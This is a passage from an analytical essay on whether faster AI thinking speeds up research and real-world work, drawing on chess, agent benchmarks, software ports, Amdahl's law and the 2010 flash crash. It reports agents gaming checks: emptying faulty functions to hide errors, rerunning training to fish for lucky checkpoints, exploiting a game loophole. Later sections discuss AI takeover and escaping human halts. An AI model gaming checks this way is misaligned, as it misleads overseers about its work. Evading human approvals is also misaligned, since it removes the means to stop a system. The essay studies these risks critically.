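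Mathematics is much more favourable, because a computer can check a proof. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof. The model doesn't have to judge its own work, and it can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for the computing. Suppose that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

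1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The checker then keeps the valid proof and discards the failures. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean.

Sotala's proposal to create millions of altered copies of a mind and delete those that get worse would need a similarly dependable test for whatever skill the copies are meant to improve. Software comes fairly close, because a computer can run a program and check the results against the expected ones, but only for cases that somebody thought to include. Business advice may take years to judge reliably. Even in mathematics, Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so somebody still has to read it.

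## Experiments on what extra thinking time achieves

The dog in Vinge's thought experiment would live through its thousand years in about nine hours if its mind ran a million times faster than normal. Vinge doubted that this would produce any human insight, but thought the dog might do better if its mind were "cleverly rewired" first. Running a mind faster lets it do more with the abilities it has, but may not give it new ones. If a mind has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem in each hour of thought, a thousandfold speed-up makes it almost certain to solve the problem within an hour, but the speed-up doesn't help a mind that has no chance of solving it.

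Most problems lie in between, and more thought improves the answer but does not guarantee a good one. Researchers can measure how much the result improves each time the thinking time doubles.

### Chess

A chess player whose Elo rating is 200 points above an opponent's can expect to score about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A modern chess engine often combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search through the moves that might follow. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card.

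Most of that gain came early. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, and the next 90,000 added only 137. Two older estimates are somewhat higher:

| Evidence | Elo points per tenfold increase | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One engine, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches per move | 137 | 41 |
| Estimate by Deep Blue's designers | 200 | 60 |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 73 |

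The last figure, from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), probably overstates the effect of speed, because the programs' methods also improved over those 62 years. At 200 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 10,000-fold speed-up would add 800 points, enough to score 99 per cent against the same engine at its original speed. But each further 200 points takes ten times as much computing power as the previous 200.

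In chess, speed can make up for a good deal of skill. Erdil, in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, rates the programs that ran on ordinary computers in 1997 at 2,400 to 2,500. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was rated about 2,800. At 200 points per tenfold increase in thinking time, those programs would have needed 30 to 100 times as long per move to match him. Extra time can make up the difference because chess has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, so a long enough search would find the best move.

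Even in chess, a better network can improve play more than a lot of extra search. The 2026 engine's designers also trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, while the full network reached 3,114 with only 10,000. The small network gained 176 points from its last tenfold increase in searches. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would need more than 20 times its 100,000 searches to match the full network's 3,114. The gap in time would be smaller than the gap in searches, since a smaller network usually takes less time per search.

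The value of extra time is harder to measure in people than in engines. A researcher can run an engine's search on the same position for twice as long, but people choose how long to think and spend more time on hard positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined online games in which strong players had between one and ten minutes each. They thought longest when an engine rated the best move only about a tenth of a pawn above the second best. Comparing long thinks with short ones would mean comparing hard positions with easy ones, and thinking might even seem to make people play worse. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) addresses this by measuring difficulty separately, for example by how many positions an engine has to examine to look 24 moves ahead.

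### Returns to longer work

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measures how AI agents' results improve over a working day. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and mathematics, which take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent works for 12 hours and can submit its work for scoring as it goes. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
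|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and 4.1 when it doubled again. The average scores follow a simple curve very closely:

score = ceiling ÷ (1 + (*h* ÷ time)^*b*)

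Here *h* is the time the model takes to reach half its ceiling, and *b* measures how steeply the score rises. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. The curve becomes smooth only when the researchers average many tasks. Their explanation is that each solved part of a task helps with related parts, so progress speeds up at first and slows as fewer parts remain. They also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching an agent has to do, so results depend on how many times the hours double.

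GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to match what Opus 4.8 did in two, so a sixfold speed-up would have made up the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is something like Vinge's dog. It scored 31 after 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 scored 39 after two. The curve through DeepSeek's scores at two, four and eight hours correctly predicts its 12-hour score and levels off at about 35. If that curve held indefinitely, DeepSeek would never reach 39. *EdgeBench* warns against treating such ceilings as absolute. Its longest runs lasted 72 hours and covered only 18 of the tasks.

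Better models have brought larger gains than more working time. On 18 tasks where all the models started from similar scores, the improvement an agent made in its first two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. Across all 134 tasks, working six times as long raised Opus 4.8's score by less than a third.

The hours on these curves include time spent running programs, so doubling a model's thinking speed would help it less than doubling its working time.

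### One long attempt or several short ones

An operator with six times as much computing power could run one agent six times faster, if the hardware allowed it, or run six agents at once. *EdgeBench* tested something close to this choice on 17 tasks. In one version, Opus 4.8 worked for 12 hours and kept its files and all the feedback it received. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch. The long attempt averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the short ones.

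With six agents working side by side, the operator would have the score of 36.1 after two hours. Reaching 43.0 in two hours would require an agent that did everything six times as fast, including its experiments. Serial speed therefore adds 6.9 points on these tasks. Six agents that shared their discoveries might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment didn't allow sharing.

Suppose a task requires a series of discoveries, each building on the one before, and an agent makes one an hour on average. In 12 hours it makes about 12. Six agents with two hours each also make about 12 in total, but many of these are the same early discoveries. The agent that gets furthest makes only about four on average.

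In one *EdgeBench* task that shows this pattern, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the data analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Between the fourth and fifth hours, the agent worked out that its largest remaining error was in the calculated motion of the two black holes, and raised its score on that part from 64 to 89. It then left that part alone and repaired one of the waveforms, which raised that score from about 47 to 95. An agent that restarted every two hours would have had to repeat four hours of discoveries before it could begin these repairs.

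Parallel attempts work better when each has time to finish and a success is easy to recognise, as in the search for a short proof that a computer can check. Starting afresh can also rescue an agent that made a bad early decision and built everything else on it.

### When more time makes things worse

*EdgeBench* plots the best score so far, which can't fall. An agent that had to submit its latest version, without scores to identify the best one, might well do worse after 12 hours than after six.

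Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy directly, as it did when the Gemma 3 models kept rechecking their running totals until they reached the limit on text length.

An agent that keeps trying will also eventually get a lucky measurement that looks like an improvement. Suppose it tests 100 changes to a program, none of which makes any difference, and each measurement has a typical random error of half a per cent. The best of the 100 will appear to improve the program by about 1.25 per cent. This false improvement grows the longer the agent works, unless somebody measures the winning version again.

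Extra rounds don't help much either if an agent finds faults but doesn't act on them. R&D World describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents wrote research papers and used automated reviewers to criticise the drafts. The automated reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. Yet the agents kept pursuing unpromising ideas, and the automated reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

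### Agents and people on larger budgets

METR (2026) proposed comparing AI agents with people by an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind every record. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

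Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured their programs again.

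These horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, and therefore the agents' horizons, because it couldn't count the time people spent on background reading and discussion.

An employer whose agent beats a person with $1,000 can't double the gain by running it twice. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run. The agents' behaviour fits this comparison. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called most of the agents' changes "fiddling with knobs" but liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way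 to load data.

The study is a better measure of what extra money achieves than of what extra thinking achieves, because experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. This was probably because the agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and used them wastefully. A faster model would have proposed experiments sooner, but not necessarily better ones. METR thinks much cheaper runs would have ended with about the same improvement.

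The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5. In later work for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on programming and optimisation tasks. The speedrun horizons are therefore probably too short for the best models of late 2026, though the reason for diminishing returns may still apply to them.

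### Epoch AI's test of AI research

Research involves invention as well as improving existing programs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a new method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access, to find a training method that improved on a strong existing one. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

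On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the gain from the human method. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

When their progress slowed, both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and more time would have allowed it more of these runs.

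The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They still didn't match its results, so at least part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea. Fable 5.1 started to build the published method but abandoned it after several bad results.

The test covered one invention and only a few models, and Epoch didn't vary the budget, so it can't show how results grow with time. It does show that thousands of dollars' worth of experiments didn't make up for whatever the models lacked. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a broader test from December 2026. It set 45 AI research tasks and measured how far each model got from a working starting point towards the best possible score. Among the best models, GPT-6.2 Astra covered 29.7 per cent of that distance on average and Fable 5.2 covered 27.4 per cent. On tasks about the first and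 largest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. However, the best possible score may be unreachable, since on some tasks it means making no errors.

### Minds that learn as they work

In all these experiments, agents could keep notes and files, but the models' weights stayed fixed while they worked. The two human NanoGPT contestants told METR that their intuition and tools improved with practice while good ideas became harder to find, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. This may be why people's progress per hour stayed steady while the agents' progress slowed. A digital mind that improved with practice might not slow down as the agents did, and experiments on fixed models can't rule that out.

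Recent tests of AI models have reopened the question of whether notes alone can produce this kind of improvement. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models played the start of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure and complicated game, 30 times each without improving. They could take notes, and their instructions encouraged them to learn from their mistakes. An experienced player scores about 20 out of 21, and all three stayed far below that. They also explored little, mostly choosing similar sets of cards each time.

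That result is already out of date. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. Some of the progress in between came from a loophole. According to Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned.

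Chess engines show what can happen when thinking changes a network's weights. In self-play training, an engine plays against itself, and its network learns to predict the moves that its searches select. The network can then suggest such moves without searching, so new searches start from a stronger network. Time spent searching therefore improves later play as well as the current move. This works in chess because every game has an indisputable result. A mind that trained itself on its own research would need an equally dependable way to tell good research from bad, or it would also learn from measurements that came out well by chance.

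## Fast AI at work in the world, and the delays it meets

Most jobs include steps that a faster mind can't hurry, such as a test that takes an hour to run or a manager who doesn't reply until Monday. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, warned that machines with many processors would disappoint people because part of every program has to run in sequence. The same reasoning applies to any worker who speeds up only part of a job.

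Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share *w* of it is waiting, which takes as long as ever. The rest is thinking, which a mind with a speed-up factor of *k* finishes *k* times sooner:

new time = *w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *k*

total gain = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *k*)

This is Amdahl's law. If 10 per cent of a job is waiting, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes it 9.9 times sooner. If half is waiting, it finishes about twice as soon:

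| Share of the job that is waiting | Gain with 10 times faster thinking | Gain with 1,000 times faster thinking | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a ten-day job includes one day of waiting, the 1,000-fold mind does the nine days of thinking in 13 minutes and then waits for a day, or nearly three years of subjective time. Thinking even faster could save at most those 13 minutes. By the same law, faster writing could speed up GPT-5.6 Sol's office tasks at most ninefold.

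The law treats waiting time as fixed. In practice, people can sometimes rearrange a job to reduce the waiting, and much of the disagreement about fast AI is over how often they can do this.

### Three large projects

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that they can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

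The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. If all of them ran throughout, each averaged:

130 billion tokens ÷ 10,000 agents ÷ 316,800 seconds = 41 tokens per second

This average of 41 tokens a second per agent is slower than the standard form of any leading model of November 2026. Some agents probably joined late, so the others would have written faster than the average. Even so, the project was fast mainly because the agents worked in parallel. A single agent writing at 41 tokens a second would have needed a century to write as much as the 10,000 agents did, though it could have avoided much of their duplicated work.

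Nobody can turn 90 years and 88 hours into a speed-up factor. Mathematicians didn't work on the problem full time for 90 years, and the agents could read what they had published. The agents also had help while they worked. According to Quanta Magazine, they were under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who made several decisions that shaped the search:

- They chose the problems, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the famous Millennium Prize problems.
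- They asked some groups of agents for a proof that the equations never break down and others for a proof that they can.
- When about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result.
- They had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the rest.

They also decided how much to spend. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports spending in the "millions of dollars". The project involved little waiting for the outside world, since the agents needed no laboratory and a computer could check the result.

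The second project was a translation. Bun is a popular program for running software written in JavaScript, and its creator wanted to move it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year, which makes the port 33 times faster by the calendar. The agents didn't save working hours, though:

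64 agents × 11 days × 24 hours ≈ 16,900 hours

3 engineers × 2,000 hours a year = 6,000 hours

The agents put in almost three times as many hours as the engineers would have, but they finished sooner because there were 64 of them and they worked through the night. They wrote 690 million tokens in all, only about 11 a second each. The true figures are a little more favourable to the agents, because 64 was the peak number. Half of them were also checking rather than writing, since for each agent that wrote code, two looked for faults and another corrected them.

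Part of the slowness came from the machine the agents shared. A single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes. Agents undid one another's work, and tests filled the disk and crashed the computer several times. Sumner had to ban the agents from running slow commands, including the compiler, which turns source code into a working program and reports errors in the code. The agents had translated everything within about three days, but none of it worked yet. Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then getting the program to pass its tests on six kinds of computer took the remaining eight days.

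Sumner spent three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude before it started, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong. At one point the agents were making errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. The project also relied on tests that people had written earlier, which contained more than a million separate checks and worked whichever language Bun was written in.

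The port was merged into Bun's main code on 14 May 2026. Anthropic, which owns Bun, was using it in one of its own products by mid-June, but on 8 July the public could still get it only as a preview. In the meantime, the team went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Preparing the new version for release therefore took at least five times as long as writing it.

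GitHub, which hosts software projects, made a similar change to the program that runs its Copilot programming agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes the result as 800,000 lines of Rust that GitHub couldn't have afforded to write before agents. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would have needed a year or two. The migration took about 14.5 weeks, between 3.6 and 7 times faster than that estimate.

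The new Bun is almost the same size, at about 780,000 lines, yet its port took 11 days. GitHub's port probably took longer partly because GitHub replaced its program piece by piece while colleagues kept adding features. The migration arrived in 128 batches, nearly two every working day, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that people reviewed the work and regular releases continued throughout. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that no human read all of the code. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Toub's teammates did much of the reviewing and built the parts that connect the program to other software.

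The comparison is rough because the two ports used different models and started from different languages. Bun's 11 days also exclude the eight weeks of checking that followed, while GitHub did much of its checking along the way. Still, the comparison suggests that how people organise a project can affect its length more than the model's speed does.

### How much of the world can be hurried

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will more likely than not bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI systems match it in total, they expect the combined effort to grow ten-million-fold over the following decade, even on cautious assumptions. After allowing for the easiest discoveries running out and researchers duplicating one another's work, they estimate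 that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much effort. They raise this figure to 10,000 to cover slow experiments and scarce equipment, and their cautious forecast is still a thousand times higher.

The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for slow experiments. Making a century of progress in a decade requires research to go ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, if more than a tenth of research time can't be shortened, no amount of extra thinking will achieve that speed.

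MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over many fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold back the rest. Medicine could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology raced ahead. Whether this works depends on how the fields are connected. Suppose AI makes half of all research 20 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. If the two halves are independent, the average gain is:

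(20 + 1) ÷ 2 = 10.5

If every advance needs work from both halves, one after the other, the gain is:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 20) = 1.9

A theorem belongs to the first kind of case, while a new drug is closer to the second, because a better molecule is no use to patients until somebody has tested it on people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a project such as curing a cancer may take some minimum time, whatever intelligence is applied to it, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He still expected powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He was very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new laboratory instruments would have to work first time.

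People who expect faster progress answer that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of thinking and ten week-long experiments, each planned from the results of the one before. A mind that thinks almost instantly cuts the total from 20 weeks to 10. If it can also work out that only two of the experiments are necessary, the project takes two weeks, a tenfold gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They add that simulations could replace some experiments, such as those in materials science and robotics, and that researchers could get more from existing data. Amodei similarly thought that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect.

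This is a good answer in principle, but the AI systems that METR and Epoch AI tested wasted many of their experiments. And simulation can replace an experiment only where scientists already understand the process well enough to model it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how soon it affects the world. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners had rearranged the whole building and retrained the workers.

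Rules can cause similar delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US regulators met in 2020 to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Greater intelligence would not shorten a notice period, but a legislature could.

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect human decisions to fall behind, and consider this dangerous. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended ones. The three projects were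 mostly of the checkable kind, because Lean could check the proof and automated tests could check most of the software. They are good evidence that AI can speed up such work, but they provide little evidence about work whose results take years to judge.

The delays people cause aren't fixed either. Genewein and colleagues note that if some thinking tasks still need people, those tasks will become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them will grow. A company whose agents finish in an hour and then wait two days for approval has a reason to drop the approval. But some of these delays are checks that let people control an AI system, so removing them makes the system harder to stop as well as faster.

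### Critch's slow-motion argument

Critch's argument about control grew out of some 12 years of explaining the risks of AI. Listeners would ask for a single story of how things could go wrong, think of a way to prevent it, and stop worrying. Critch therefore starts more generally, by showing slow-motion footage of people on a station platform, who look almost like statues. Critch then asks listeners to imagine AI systems all over the world that act ten million times faster than people, and so have ten million years of their own time in each of ours. People would resemble plants or rocks to such systems, and might fare as badly as plants often do under humans.

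The figure of ten million comes from comparing transistors with neurons, and nothing in the evidence supports it as a speed of thought. It is also far higher than the slowdown in the film, which one viewer calculated as 26 times, since the camera took 1,300 frames a second and the video plays 50. That is about how many times faster Claude Fable 5.2 writes than people talk. If the film were slowed ten million times, the train would take nearly a year and a half to stop. But the argument doesn't depend on so large a factor. One commenter thought a hundredfold speed-up was entirely plausible and would leave most of the argument intact.

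The main objection was that thinking faster doesn't make anything else move faster. An AI that takes over a military drone saves the time a human operator would need to approve each shot, but the drone still flies at its usual speed. Moving it 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. To get better machines, an AI would have to have them built in existing factories, at the speed those factories work. It would also have to deal with people, who would read messages and change their minds no faster than they do now.

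Critch replied that, for somebody who sees no risk at all, the video improves understanding more than most short arguments do. A popular alternative argument is that people don't respect gorillas or ants very much, so an AI may not respect people. Critch thought this argument relied on many assumptions about how an AI's mind would be built, whereas an AI would probably have a speed advantage in most possible futures. This is a reasonable defence of the video as an introduction, but it doesn't answer the objection about physical speed.

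Other participants answered it more directly. One pointed out that if human steps slow an AI down, AIs that avoid those steps will have an advantage over those that don't. The same person imagined a war or a business rivalry in which one side could act on only four days a year. That side would be at a terrible disadvantage, even if it could discuss its plans in complete secrecy. Another suggested that an AI could hold thousands of conversations at once, earn money and hire people to do physical work.

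An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once without thinking any faster than a person, because that depends on throughput. Faster thinking would let it prepare more before each reply. At 750 tokens a second, a model can write about 560 words of reasoning in a one-second pause, without the other person noticing a delay. That would be useful to a manipulator, but an AI that relies on hired people still has to wait for them to do the work, and somebody may notice what is happening in the meantime.

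The objection is therefore strongest against plans that involve building or moving things, and weakest against harm done entirely inside computers. The best-documented case of such harm involved programs much simpler than any language model.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment fund began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A person had chosen the selling program and its settings, which made it sell faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20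 minutes.

High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell more than 5 per cent. In the last 15 seconds of the fall, the price dropped 1.7 per cent while the high-speed programs traded 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. People who might have bought at such low prices had no time to work out whether the fall was genuine.

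At 2:45:28, a safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause was hardly long enough for a person to understand the market, but it interrupted the selling and gave new buyers time to appear. It worked because it was automatic, whereas a human supervisor would have had only a few seconds to recognise the problem and decide to act.

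Other pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after a sudden price change so that staff could examine the situation. When these programs stopped, many individual shares had almost no buyers left. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Stopping everyone at once can protect a market, but when only some firms stop, the remaining trades can happen at absurd prices.

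Regulators then introduced a five-minute halt for any single share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and later replaced it with moving limits on prices. Halts caused their own problems on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 occurred and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

The flash crash shows that automated systems can do damage faster than people can respond, even when nobody intends it and the systems have little intelligence. Recovery was easy because every trade passed through exchanges that could stop it, had chosen in advance what would trigger a halt, and could cancel the worst trades afterwards. An AI copying itself between computers in several countries would not have to pass through any one place where somebody could halt it, and nobody can cancel physical damage.

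### Speed in contests

Amdahl's law limits how much sooner a fast mind finishes a job, but in a race, a slight lead may be enough to win. Suppose two trading programs each wait 100 milliseconds for the same news, then the first decides in one millisecond and the second in two. The first program thinks twice as fast but finishes only 1 per cent sooner. It still gets the trade every time, unless random delays are larger than its lead.

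Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, gives several examples of speed providing an advantage. A trader who is a nanosecond slower than a rival may miss most of the profitable trades and start losing money. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because the camera detects which shape a person's hand is forming and the robot makes the winning one before the person has finished. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, gained much of its early advantage from controlling its units with superhuman speed and precision. Gwern adds that a virus, though extremely unintelligent, can overwhelm its host by multiplying faster than the host can respond.

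These contests have short rounds, and a player can win a round by reacting first. In longer contests, a slower player has more chance to compensate with skill. Gwern describes speed, intelligence and the power to act as partial substitutes, so a somewhat smarter robot hand can make up for being much slower. A war or a political campaign also includes months of building, travelling and persuading, when a lead of a few milliseconds doesn't help. But it may also include short contests, such as an attack on a computer network, where the defenders need automated systems at least as fast as the attacker's.

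People can also change the rules so that speed counts for less. The American stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays each one by about 350 microseconds so that the exchange can update its prices before the fastest traders exploit old ones. DeepMind limited how many actions AlphaStar could take, so that it had to win by strategy. Exchanges and game designers can impose such limits because they set the rules, but an attacker on the open internet has no reason to accept them.
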